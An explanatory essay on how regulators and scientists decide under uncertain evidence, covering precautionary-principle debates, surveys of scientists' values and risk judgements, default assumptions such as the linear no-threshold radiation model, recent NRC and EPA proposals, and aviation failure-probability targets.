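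The company could treat every possibility as equally likely instead of choosing an attitude, but its decision would then depend on how it lists the possibilities. If it lists "dangerous" and "not dangerous", the chance of danger is 50 per cent. Releasing is then worth 0 on average, safeguards 2 and holding 0, so the company should use safeguards. If it splits "dangerous" into "dangerous through accident" and "dangerous through misuse" and gives each of the three possibilities a third, the chance of danger becomes 67 per cent and it should hold. Sunstein also calls the principle of equal likelihood arbitrary, because people who know nothing about the probabilities have no more reason to think them equal than unequal.

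Maximin also has problems. In an example from Sunstein, a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year, or at worst a net loss of $10 million. A government that follows maximin bans the technology to avoid a loss it could easily bear. The government might also spend everything it has on preventing one catastrophe of unknown probability, and have nothing left for very bad hazards that have a 90 per cent chance of happening.

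### The precautionary principle

A precautionary approach means taking precautions against a possible serious harm before anyone has shown it to be real or likely. Many laws and treaties endorse this approach as the precautionary principle, though its wording varies a great deal. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In the Wingspread statement of 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists went further, writing that people should take precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, and that those who want to carry out the activity should bear the burden of proof.

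Neither text gives a rule for choosing between particular options, and philosophers and economists disagree about which rule would fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, but it might also recover without treatment or die despite it. The treatment would also do some harm to animals that drink the water. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

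Hansson and the economists Chisholm and Clarke all want to be cautious, but they disagree about whether to treat the lake. The worst result of treating it is −17, because the lake might die and the animals might suffer as well. The worst result of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. Minimax regret favours treatment, because the maximum regret is 5 for treating the lake and 7 for leaving it alone. Hansson sides with maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret as a reading of the precautionary principle because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

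A more basic objection is that precautions carry risks too. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein argued that a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires officials to regulate anything that might endanger people or the environment, however weak the evidence and however high the cost, forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. For example, slow approval of medicines protects patients from badly tested drugs but deprives others of drugs that would have saved them, and a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal.

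Sunstein's most detailed example was a proposal to lower the American limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. This might save more than 100 lives a year or as few as six, at a cost of over $200 million. Spending on regulation may also cause deaths by making people poorer, though researchers dispute whether this effect exists. On the most pessimistic estimate Sunstein cites, one death for every $7 million spent, the new limit could cause nearly 30 deaths a year. He did not endorse that figure, but he argued that anyone who takes every speculative risk seriously has to take this one seriously too.

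Weaker versions of the principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, escape the objection, but Sunstein thought that no reasonable person would disagree with them. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel uses the name "dilemma objection" for this pair of criticisms, that the principle is either trivial or incoherent. He answers the charge of triviality by arguing that even the weak version rules out decision methods that leave officials stuck when the science is uncertain. A cost-benefit analysis that cannot begin until someone supplies a probability would be one such method. Officials have also not always followed the weak version, and often ignored early warnings about materials such as asbestos because nobody had yet proved that the materials caused disease.

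The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) replies to the charge of incoherence by limiting the principle's scope. He takes three conditions for using maximin from John Rawls's theory of justice: people lack reliable probabilities, they care little about the gains they would give up, and the other options could have unacceptable results. Gardiner thinks climate change arguably meets all three. The condition about gains is the main difficulty, because stabilising emissions would cost an estimated 2 per cent of world production. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who says such a loss would delay the doubling of Americans' income from 2060 to 2062.

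Gardiner later added that the threat must be realistic. According to the philosopher Hopster, everyone who works on the principle seems to agree on this. But as Sunstein notes, dismissing a threat as unrealistic involves a rough judgement of its probability. Even this rule for cases without probabilities therefore relies on them to some extent.

Sunstein also doubts that real disputes often meet the condition about gains. Stopping every worst case of climate change would make energy much more expensive and some people much poorer. Gardiner had also offered genetically modified crops as a suitable case for the rule, but Sunstein observes that this example now looks badly out of date. This is a weakness in the rule, because the people who apply it have to judge in advance which gains they can do without.

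Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. The company in the table illustrates this. Its possible gain of 20 is too large to ignore, so Gardiner's rule does not apply. If the gain from releasing a harmless product were only 1, and safeguards were not available, the rule would apply and the company should hold. But minimax regret would give the same answer, and so would treating danger and harmlessness as equally likely. A case where nearly all the rules agree does not show which rule to follow when they conflict.

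Steel's own solution relies on proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. He divides it into two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against that precaution. Efficiency means choosing the cheapest of the precautions that pass this test. For example, the version "ban anything that might cause irreversible harm" cannot justify a ban on nuclear power if the ban would lead to more coal burning, which might also cause irreversible harm. Officials would then need another version, perhaps one that requires more evidence or recommends something milder, such as stricter reactor standards.

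This answers the charge that the principle forbids everything, but somebody still has to make a value judgement about how much evidence and how serious a harm should trigger a precaution. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and denies that any single rule or formula could capture the idea. Sunstein has meanwhile moved closer to the other side. His 2024 article accepts strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be unwise. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by preventing it. For the hardest cases, he writes, "nothing in decision theory can specify that judgment".

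### When values make no difference

Weak evidence does not always make a decision depend on values, because sometimes one option is better whatever the facts turn out to be. In an example of Sunstein's, a cybersecurity rule would cost $100 million, and analysts can say only that its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion. Even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost, so an optimist and a pessimist would both adopt the rule, without needing to know the probability of any outcome in the range.

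Such cases may settle only part of a decision. If the company in the table found safeguards that cost it nothing, releasing with safeguards would be worth −8 or +20, while releasing without them would still be worth −20 or +20. Nobody who accepts these figures would release the product without safeguards. Whether to release it at all would still depend on attitude or belief.

People also have to accept the figures. The benefits of a safety rule are often lives saved, and an official who puts a lower value on a life might move the bottom of the range below $100 million. In that case, a value judgement has already entered the estimate through the price put on a life.

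Differences in values also don't affect the decision when the stakes are very lopsided. Suppose assessors can say only that the chance of a disaster is between 1 and 40 per cent, and a precaution that would certainly prevent it costs a thousandth as much as the damage. Someone who compares the two costs should take the precaution at any probability above 0.1 per cent. Someone who counts the cost of the precaution five times as heavily, perhaps because it falls on poor families, has a threshold of 0.5 per cent. Both thresholds are below 1 per cent, so both people would take the precaution, and better evidence would be of little use to either. If the precaution cost a tenth as much as the damage, the thresholds would be 10 and 50 per cent, and the two people might well disagree.

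Values matter most when the range of probabilities the evidence allows overlaps with the thresholds at which people would take the precaution. Better studies can end the overlap by narrowing that range, and engineers can end it by making the precaution cheaper, which lowers the thresholds. Politicians who want agreement are sometimes more likely to get a cheaper precaution than a decisive study.

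### Whether values should wait for the evidence

In all these examples, people look at the evidence first and then consult their values about what it doesn't settle. Many philosophers who reject the value-free ideal describe science in the same way. Brown (2013), in *Values in Science beyond Underdetermination and Inductive Risk*, finds this order in both of their main arguments: what he calls the gap argument, and the argument from inductive risk, in which values determine how much evidence is enough.

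The gap argument starts from the fact that scientists cannot test a hypothesis in isolation. A toxicologist who predicts from rat studies that a chemical will make people ill also assumes, among other things, that people respond to it as rats do. If the prediction fails, she can give up the hypothesis or the assumption. Several combinations of hypotheses and assumptions may fit all the evidence so far, so scientists need some other basis for choosing between them. Defenders of the argument say that social values can be a legitimate basis. For instance, scientists might accept the hypothesis whose acceptance would do the least harm.

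The philosopher Philip Kitcher thought that a gap between the evidence and a conclusion threatened the value-free ideal only if no possible evidence could close it. Brown disagrees because scientists and officials often have to act while the gap is still open, and it doesn't help them that their successors might be able to decide without values.

Critics answer that scientists could fill the gap without values by preferring the simpler hypothesis, tossing a coin, or waiting. Magnus replies that tossing a coin is also a practical decision. Someone may toss a coin to choose between two restaurants because lunch is not worth a long discussion, and that is a judgement about what matters. A regulator who tossed a coin over E171 would likewise have decided that neither mistake was bad enough to deserve more thought. Waiting is often reasonable, but it costs money, and people may suffer harm or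 go without benefits in the meantime.

Brown objects that both arguments put evidence strictly ahead of values, so that evidence always overrides values when the two conflict. He calls this ordering the lexical priority of evidence. He shares its aim of preventing wishful thinking but gives two reasons for rejecting it.

His first reason is that evidence can be noisy, unrepresentative or irrelevant, and people may not know why. Opponents of Copernicus argued that if the Earth moved, a stone dropped from a tower would not land at its foot. The stone did land there, and Galileo needed great ingenuity to show that this did not refute Copernicus. Scientists who always deferred to the apparent evidence would have abandoned a theory that was right about the Earth's motion.

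Ana, Ben and Carl would face a similar problem if they came to distrust the strong test. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the laboratory mixed up its samples, so that its result is no better than a coin toss. An alarm then multiplies the odds of danger by about 9 instead of 200, and the probability is 49 per cent instead of 95.7. Carl, whose threshold is 50 per cent, now allows the product while the others restrict it, so a modest doubt about the evidence has made the decision depend on their values again.

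Brown's second reason is that lexical priority treats value judgements as if they were mere preferences. People can give reasons for a value judgement, and can learn from experience whether living by it turns out as well as they expected. Scientists are sometimes justified in doubting a result because it conflicts with a well-supported theory, and Brown thinks a well-supported value judgement can also justify such doubt. He wants scientists to treat evidence and values as equally open to revision, and to look for a conclusion that fits both and solves the problem they began with.

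Magnus denies that the argument from inductive risk puts evidence first. Magnus argues that scientists cannot reach any conclusion without weighing the possible errors, so the evidence alone never favours a choice that could then override their values. Brown had considered a similar objection, which he credits to Magnus, and answered that putting evidence first matters only when evidence and values favour different conclusions.

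Brown's first reason seems right, but it supports his conclusion less than he suggests. Galileo's grounds for doubting the tower argument came from physics, and the officials' grounds for doubting their test would come from the laboratory's records, so neither requires a moral judgement. His conclusion therefore depends mostly on his second reason, which is more convincing as a case for checking evidence than for rejecting it. A regulator who cares a great deal about children's health has a good reason to pay for a second reading of the slides when the first clears a chemical that children eat, but that concern does not make the first reading any more likely to be wrong.

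To guard against wishful thinking, Brown requires inquirers to remain open to surprise and to set evidence aside only if they can still solve their problem. This works well enough for an engineer who distrusts a calculation for moral reasons, because whether the bridge stands will show if the engineer was right. It offers much less protection with low doses of radiation, where the experiment that could expose a mistake is too large to run. An official who mistakenly set aside evidence about low doses because of her values would probably never find out.

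## Do people's values shape how they read uncertain evidence?

Rudner left it to psychologists and sociologists to find out how scientists handle uncertain evidence. Researchers have since surveyed toxicologists, physicians and physicists, and run experiments on scientists and the public. They have mostly found that people with different values judge uncertain evidence differently, but have had more trouble explaining why.

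A toxicologist at a chemical company might advise that a solvent is safe at low doses for different reasons. She might believe it because she wants it to be true, in which case her values have distorted her view of the facts. She might be unsure about the solvent but think that officials should restrict products only on strong evidence, which is a judgement about caution rather than a mistake about the facts. Or she might have spent twenty years watching workers handle the solvent without falling ill, so that experience has shaped her prior beliefs. Her advice would be the same in each case, so researchers could not identify her reason from a survey that recorded only the advice.

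People are more likely to reach the conclusions they want to reach, a distortion psychologists call motivated reasoning. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes two kinds of goal that affect how people think: accuracy goals, or wanting to be right, and directional goals, or wanting a particular answer. A person can have both at once. For example, a coffee drinker who reads a study finding that coffee is unhealthy may want to know the truth and also hope the study is wrong.

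Hutmacher and colleagues think researchers still lack a good way to tell motivated reasoning from other causes of bias. They point out that to recognise a biased judgement, one has to know what an unbiased one would look like. This is especially difficult when evidence is missing. For example, researchers can't measure how far a scientist's belief about a low dose of radiation is from the truth if nobody knows what that dose does.

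### Employers, votes and cancer

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration held two months of hearings on a proposed standard for identifying and regulating substances that cause cancer. The charitable explanation for the arguments at the hearings was that scientists disagreed about the science.

Lynn (1986), in *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, suspected that experts' politics and employers helped shape how they read uncertain evidence. She interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists (specialists in workplace hazards) who worked for industry, government or universities.

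Lynn asked whether carcinogens in general have a safe threshold, as some scientists had argued for dioxin. The National Research Council's 1983 committee had found no conclusive biological evidence either way. Among the industry scientists, 80 per cent believed in thresholds, as did a majority of the academics, compared with 37 per cent of the government scientists. Lynn also asked whether a substance that conclusively causes tumours in animals should count as a carcinogen that poses a risk to people. In this case, 27 per cent of industry scientists agreed, compared with 52 per cent of academics and 69 per cent of government scientists.

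The answers also varied with people's politics. In Lynn's figures, 31 of the 39 people who had voted for Ronald Reagan in 1980 believed in thresholds (79 per cent), compared with 18 of the 36 who had voted for Jimmy Carter (50 per cent). People who believed in thresholds were also far more likely than those who doubted them to say that Americans had become too sensitive to risk (57 per cent against 16 per cent).

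These are large differences for a small sample. The differences between employers remained when Lynn controlled for age, region, religion and father's education. But her figures on voting combine the three groups of employees. About three-quarters of the industry scientists had voted for Reagan, so politics might predict belief in thresholds partly because it predicts where people work.

Her question about animals also mixes fact with policy. A scientist who says that a substance "should be considered" a carcinogen may mean that it probably causes cancer in people, or that officials should treat it as if it did. The threshold question is more clearly about facts, so the gap in answers to it is better evidence that the scientists' factual beliefs differed. The industry scientists did not simply care less about cancer, since 89 per cent of them supported reducing cancer risks even if prices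 rose.

Experience may explain some of the pattern. Older academics were more likely than younger ones to believe in thresholds. Lynn suggests that they had entered the field in the 1930s and 1940s, when workers' exposures were high and the right advice seemed clear, and that the policies of the 1970s may have seemed overprotective to them.

Other surveys found similar divisions. In *Intuitive toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) reported differences between toxicologists in industry, universities and government, and sharp disagreement about whether animal studies can predict effects on people. In a Canadian survey, *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, toxicologists' technical judgements correlated with their gender and worldviews (their general attitudes to society).

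The pattern has also appeared in a more recent dispute over whether chemicals that interfere with hormones do harm at low doses. According to *Subconscious value influences on science* (2025), scientists linked to the chemical industry tend to doubt it, those linked to environmental groups tend to accept it, and academics fall in between. The article lists several possible reasons. Scientists may choose employers they feel comfortable with, employers may choose scientists whose views they like, colleagues may influence one another, and everyone may have an interest in their organisation's success. Only some of these involve a scientist's values changing how she reads a study. For example, if a company hires scientists who already believe there is a dose below which these chemicals are harmless, its staff will share that view even if each of them reached it carefully.

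### From beliefs about radiation to safety standards

Surveys can better separate belief from caution if they ask about each. Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts’ Beliefs to Safety Standards*, asked about both for low doses of radiation, the problem that led Weinberg to write about trans-science. They sent questionnaires to two groups likely to disagree. One was the staff of four American national laboratories, two of which do research on nuclear weapons. The other was the Action Network of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an organisation that has long raised concerns about nuclear safety. Somewhat more than half of each group replied, and the analysis covered the 872 laboratory staff and 865 UCS members who had a master's degree or a doctorate.

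The questionnaire explained that the data on low doses were inconclusive and showed three possible curves. On the threshold curve, small doses do almost no harm. On the linear curve, harm is proportional to dose. On the supralinear curve, small doses do more harm than they do on the linear curve. Respondents chose the curve they thought was most likely to be correct, and then the one officials should assume when setting safety standards. The table gives the percentages.

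| Curve | Laboratories: most likely | Laboratories: for standards | UCS: most likely | UCS: for standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 70 | 28 | 48 | 16 |
| Linear | 12 | 43 | 21 | 36 |
| Supralinear | 3 | 17 | 10 | 36 |
| Don't know | 15 | 12 | 21 | 12 |

Many scientists recommended a stricter standard than their own best guess about the facts would support. Excluding "don't know" answers, 53 per cent of the laboratory staff and 50 per cent of the UCS members did so, while fewer than 1 per cent of either group recommended a more lenient one. Rudner's argument implies that anyone who thinks underestimating the risk from radiation is worse than overestimating it should choose a stricter standard in this way.

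The laboratory and UCS groups were about equally likely to add caution, but they started from different beliefs. Values and training may both have contributed to that difference. Engineers made up 47 per cent of the laboratory sample and 11 per cent of the UCS sample, while life scientists made up 4 and 29 per cent. Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic (1997), in *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists*, found that life scientists saw more risk in nuclear technology than physical scientists did. Women also saw more risk than men, and neither scientific training nor attitudes to technology accounted for this.

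Barke and colleagues then looked at which scientists added the most caution. Some who thought the threshold curve most likely chose the supralinear curve for standards. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of egalitarian views was associated with about 35 per cent higher odds of switching to the supralinear curve rather than keeping the threshold curve. Each extra point of willingness to let society impose risks on individuals was associated with about 27 per cent lower odds. Scientists who preferred to leave technical decisions to experts, or who gave more weight to jobs and costs than to the environment, were also less likely to switch. Whether they called themselves liberal or conservative made no significant difference once the analysis included these more specific attitudes.

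The smaller step, from the threshold curve to the linear one, was less closely related to values. Egalitarian views and willingness to impose risks did not predict it, although a preference for leaving decisions to experts still did. Because the linear curve was the usual basis for regulation, scientists with different values could have chosen it as the conventional cautious option.

Together, these attitudes, age, gender and field accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in how much caution scientists added. Barke and colleagues take this as evidence against critics who think that politics overwhelms scientific advice. That seems fair for political attitudes, but the remaining 83 per cent need not come from the evidence. The questionnaire had no question about how many billions in unnecessary spending scientists would accept to prevent one death from cancer, which is close to the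 value judgement that matters most here. It also did not distinguish scientists who were barely persuaded of the threshold curve from those who were nearly certain of it, although the first group has much more reason to guard against being wrong.

### What scientists add when they know the name

In all these surveys, people's values were linked to their jobs and training, which makes the effects hard to separate. An experiment can avoid this problem by changing one thing and assigning people to groups at random. For *The Interplay of Science, Values, and Experiences Among Scientists*, Carlo, Lee and colleagues (1992) telephoned 1,461 epidemiologists, toxicologists, physicians and general scientists and read each a short description of the evidence on dioxin, radon or environmental tobacco smoke (smoke from other people's cigarettes). The researchers wrote the descriptions to reflect mainstream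 scientific opinion. Half the scientists heard the name of the substance, and the other half heard only "Substance X", "Y" or "Z".

Of the scientists who knew they were judging tobacco smoke, 70 per cent called it a serious environmental health hazard, compared with 33 per cent of those who heard the same description of "Substance X". Knowing the name also raised the share who thought that ordinary background exposure required public health intervention from 41 to 85 per cent. For radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, 91 per cent of those who knew the name considered it a hazard, compared with 78 per cent of those who did not. The name "dioxin" had a smaller effect, raising the share who saw a serious hazard from 42 to 51 per cent, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

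So scientists were judging more than the evidence they had just heard. Carlo and colleagues suggest that values and experiences may have influenced the ratings, and they call for more research. But the name also gives scientists relevant information. A physician who hears "tobacco smoke" can recall studies that the description left out, or patients with lung disease, and it would be odd to ignore them. When asked about intervention, she also knows what she would be restricting. Keeping smoke out of an office is a minor restriction compared with banning a Substance X that might, for all she knows, be essential to making medicines. A scientist could therefore answer differently when the substance is named, without any motivated reasoning.

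Dioxin had a bad reputation, but scientists rated it almost the same whether or not it was named. This result also suggests that a frightening name is not enough to change their ratings.

### Reading a vague range

When experts report a range instead of a single number, as Betz recommends, readers have to judge which parts of the range are most likely. In *Seeing What You Want to See*, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) report two studies in which people's motivations and worldviews affected that judgement.

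The topics included climate change and American gun laws, according to *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) describes the climate result. Participants saw a range for the predicted rise in average global temperature. Those who accepted climate change more readily tended to think the middle or top of the range was most likely, while those who accepted it less readily tended to think every value was equally likely or the low values were more likely.

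Such differences could easily change a decision. Suppose assessors report that a product has between a 1 and a 40 per cent chance of being dangerous, and two officials would both restrict it if they put the chance above 20 per cent. One assumes that the low values are most likely, with the likelihood falling steadily to zero at the top of the range. Her average is 14 per cent, so she allows the product. The other assumes the reverse, gets an average of 27 per cent, and restricts it. Both assumptions are consistent with the report.

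The effect remained when Dieckmann and colleagues controlled for people's skill with numbers and general reasoning ability, so poor arithmetic does not seem to explain it. It shrank when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear, which suggests that people's outlook has more influence when a message is open to interpretation.

It is less certain whether this is motivated reasoning. Someone with good reasons to expect severe warming can reasonably think the true figure lies high in a range, just as the worrier and the sceptic in the earlier example started from different priors. Clearer instructions would reduce the effect under either explanation, because people would have less to fill in from their wishes or priors. Researchers could separate the two explanations by paying people for accurate answers. If the gap then narrowed, some of it had probably come from what people wanted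 to believe.

EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) notes that when Dieckmann's group gave people a graph and text showing that the middle values of a range were the most likely, some still thought the extreme values were more likely. The guidance attributes such readings partly to unclear wording, but also to distrust of scientific advice and to people choosing a figure that might influence a political decision. It recommends that assessors describe the distribution behind any range and give a central estimate. If the assessors have good grounds for that estimate, an official who reads "1 to 40 per cent, most likely about 10" has less freedom to choose a figure than one who reads only "1 to 40 per cent".

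### Whether the influence grows as evidence weakens

If missing evidence gives values more influence, people with different values should disagree more when the evidence is weak than when it is strong. Studies need to compare both cases, because people who disagree about weak evidence might disagree just as much about strong evidence.

Lynn concluded that scientists' choices between models correlate with their politics when the data cannot show which model is right, but her main examples were unsettled questions, so she had no settled ones to compare them with. Barke and colleagues expected values to matter less as evidence on radiation accumulated, but their survey did not compare weaker with stronger evidence. The published version of their study, *Reconciling scientists' beliefs about radiation risks and social norms* (2007), nevertheless calls the survey an experiment. The telephone experiment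 varied the name but not the description.

The studies of numerical ranges come closest to testing this, because the researchers varied how much people knew about what a range meant. Even then, they clarified the message without improving the science behind it.

In *The Precautionary Principle in Context*, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2007) surveyed American and European subscribers to the journal *Science* to examine scientists' certainty about radiation and climate change. Scientists who felt more certain about an issue recommended less precaution for radiation but more for climate change.

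The two results may be less contradictory than they look. If most of the scientists who felt certain about radiation thought low doses were harmless, they had little reason for extra caution. Anyone certain that emissions cause dangerous warming had a strong reason to cut emissions. In both cases, greater certainty would then move people towards the decision their beliefs supported. But scientists can feel certain without good evidence, and their values may affect how certain they feel.

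A more direct test would measure people's values, then randomly give them either a weak or a strong study of the same unfamiliar chemical. Researchers would ask separately how likely the chemical was to be dangerous and how likely danger would have to be before officials should restrict it. If values distort beliefs mainly when evidence is weak, cautious and bold people should give more similar estimates of the danger after the strong study than after the weak one. If values affect only how cautious people are, the two groups should give similar estimates after either study and disagree about restriction mainly after the weak one.

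## What have regulators done when a risk could not be measured?

Regulators have usually handled missing data with general rules, because there are too many gaps to treat each one as a new problem. The rules set what to assume, how much risk to allow or how much to spend on reducing it, and officials apply them to one product after another. When the National Research Council published its 1983 report, scientists had tested only about 7,000 of more than five million known substances to see whether they caused cancer. Some 1,500 agents had reportedly caused cancer in animals, but scientists had definitely linked fewer than 30 to cancer in people, so an agency that waited for proof in people would have regulated almost nothing.

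### Default assumptions

The 1983 committee called default assumptions "inference guidelines". For example, assessors need one to decide whether to scale a harmful dose from rats to people by body weight or by body surface area. A 70-kilogram person weighs 200 times as much as a 350-gram rat but has only about 34 times the surface area, so scaling by surface area makes a chemical look about six times as dangerous as scaling by weight does. If nobody knows which method is right for a new chemical, an agency that would rather overestimate the danger than underestimate it has a reason to choose surface area.

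According to the National Academies' summary, agencies wanted guidelines partly to avoid arguing the same general question in every case. The committee added that companies could then predict decisions. It also wanted assessors to be able to depart from a guideline when they had unusual evidence about a particular substance. Somebody then has to decide how much evidence is enough, so a guideline's default assumption also sets the burden of proof. If assessors assume that no dose of a carcinogen is safe, the manufacturer has to show that a safe dose exists. Under the opposite default, the agency would have to show that small doses do harm. When the evidence is weak, neither side can do this, and the default stands.

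### A straight line or a safe dose

The most disputed default concerns doses too low to study. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed this problem for radiation in a rule it proposed in July 2026. Among survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, cancer risk rises in proportion to dose above about 10 rem. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and Americans receive about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.) At lower doses, ordinary variation in cancer rates increasingly hides any effect.

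Regulators have to choose between the linear no-threshold model, in which cancer risk falls in a straight line to zero as the dose falls to zero, and a threshold model, in which doses below a certain level cause no cancer.

Suppose a million people each receive 0.1 rem, which is the most that US rules normally allow a nuclear facility to give a member of the public in a year. Standard estimates say that 10 rem raises a person's lifetime chance of dying of cancer by about 0.5 percentage points. On the straight line, a dose a hundred times smaller carries a hundredth of that risk:

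0.5% × (0.1 / 10) = 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000

If the risk from radiation rises in a straight line from zero dose, 50 people in a group of a million would die. If there is a safe level at 1 rem, none would. Some scientists would make the line less steep at low doses, because cells seem to cope better with small amounts of damage. Halving the slope would reduce the 50 deaths to 25, but only a safe level would reduce them to zero.

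Counting deaths would not show which answer is right. The NRC cites an estimate that 20 per cent of Americans will die of solid cancers, or 200,000 of the million. That number would vary by about 400 between such groups by chance alone, so nobody would notice 50 more deaths.

If officials use the straight line but a safe level exists, power companies, hospitals and their customers pay for protection that prevents no cancers. If they assume a safe level but the straight line is right, 50 people die, and their families never learn that radiation was the cause. The National Research Council noticed a similar imbalance in disputes about chemicals, where the companies that would pay for a restriction can easily identify themselves and estimate their losses, but the people it would save usually cannot.

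Scientists' views on safe doses have also changed. In a 1997 article in Resources, the magazine of an American research institute, James Wilson and J. W. Anderson recall that toxicologists once believed every poison had a harmless dose. During the arguments over nuclear testing in the 1950s, scientists came to assume that carcinogens had none, in large part because this seemed more prudent. By the 1990s, safe doses seemed likely again, mainly because of evidence from research on how cancers develop.

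### American policy in 2025 and 2026

When the NRC adopted the linear model in 1991, it acknowledged that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer. It chose the model "as a policy matter", because it had no convincing evidence of a safe level. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the model, along with the rule that operators keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the resulting proposal as potentially the most significant revision of the NRC's radiation standards since 1991.

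The NRC proposes to keep the straight-line model because it found no suitable alternative. It considered setting limits at a safe dose but rejected the idea for lack of scientific consensus. It cites a 2020 analysis that concluded that a safe level, if there is one, is no higher than 1 rem. Workers may currently receive up to 5 rem a year, so a limit that kept them below a safe dose might have to be stricter than the current one.

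The main change would be to drop ALARA, the general duty on operators to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Operators would instead have to take stronger measures as doses passed fixed levels below the legal limit. According to the NRC, operators and inspectors had come to treat almost any possible reduction as compulsory, and companies often spent far more per unit of dose avoided than the agency's guidance suggested.

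AIP, a physics organisation, gives $5,200 per person-rem avoided as an example of a reasonable cost. A person-rem is one rem received by one person. On the straight line used above, 2,000 person-rem cause about one death, so the figure implies spending about $10 million to prevent one death. If small doses are harmless, the same spending prevents none. An operator can use the figure to decide when to stop reducing doses, but only because somebody has already chosen a model and a dollar value for a life.

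Critics in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* object that the NRC has confirmed the science behind ALARA while abandoning the principle. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, notes that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses. In the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh says the dose limits will not change, but the proposal would let operators apply for higher public limits in particular cases.

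Both sides accept the linear model for now, so they mainly disagree about how much effort a small predicted reduction in risk is worth. In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to drop ALARA, explaining that the rule required only reasonable measures. It still considers that explanation correct, but it now gives more weight to the costs, under an order whose aims include quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. New evidence about cancer seems to have played little part in the change.

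The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, according to Fortune (2026). Speakers at a meeting that AIP covered said the NRC's final rules were due in November 2026.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has moved further from the straight line for formaldehyde, a gas that factories use to make wood products, plastics and paints. In January 2025 it published an evaluation with a linear estimate of cancer risk. In December, *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) proposed a threshold instead. EPA still holds that high exposures over long periods can cause cancer, but now reasons that keeping formaldehyde below the level that irritates people's eyes and airways will also protect them from cancer.

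The draft also shows how much can depend on a safety factor. EPA calculates a margin by dividing a reference concentration for irritation by the concentration that workers breathe, then compares it with a required minimum. *Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (Bohaty, 2025) gives the figures for recycling. In the January evaluation, a typical worker's margin was 2.31, below the required 3. The new draft uses a lower reference concentration, which cuts the margin to 1.38, but it requires a margin of only 1, so the typical exposure now passes even though it has not changed. EPA argues that the lower requirement is justified because formaldehyde irritates on contact, so differences in how people's bodies process it matter little.

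EPA had scientific support for a threshold before the government changed. Its advisory committee on chemicals criticised the linear estimate in August 2024, and many members thought formaldehyde causes cancer mainly without directly damaging DNA. EPA's leaders at the time told staff to keep using the estimate anyway, and their successors reversed that instruction. A commentary in the National Law Review welcomes the new figure as closer to those of other authorities. UCSF PRHE, a research group at the University of California, San Francisco, objects that EPA is assuming zero cancer risk below the threshold and would severely underestimate the harm. That earlier scientific support makes it hard to dismiss the change as mere politics, but two sets of leaders with the same advice still made different decisions about when to depart from the default.

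According to EPA's *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde*, the calculation is a draft, and EPA still considers formaldehyde an unreasonable risk. Critics quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *EPA's Formaldehyde Proposal Offers Clue for Future Carcinogens* (2025) expect EPA to reuse the calculation's method for other chemicals, so the method may matter more than the conclusion about formaldehyde.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

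Aviation regulators start from a number for the risk they will allow. Under American and European guidance, each kind of system failure that would be catastrophic for an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains where the number came from:

1. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours.
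2. Faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours.
3. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse.
4. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them.

The guidance calls the assumption of a hundred failures arbitrary. The value judgement comes in the third step, because accident records cannot establish whether passengers should accept the crash rate they document.

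Nobody can directly observe a failure this rare in a new aircraft. Even a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would take 20 years to reach a billion hours. Engineers measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The overall goal of one accident per ten million hours is easier to check, because the same fleet would have about five such accidents a year if it barely met the goal. Investigators examine each crash, so regulators can find out where a calculation went wrong.

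Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct a fault in an automatic system that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down, so it did not class the fault as catastrophic, and the strictest limit on failure probability did not apply. The system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Regulators do not ask for a failure probability for software, because no practical amount of testing could confirm one as low as one in a billion. Instead, they require developers to follow stricter procedures where an error could do more harm.

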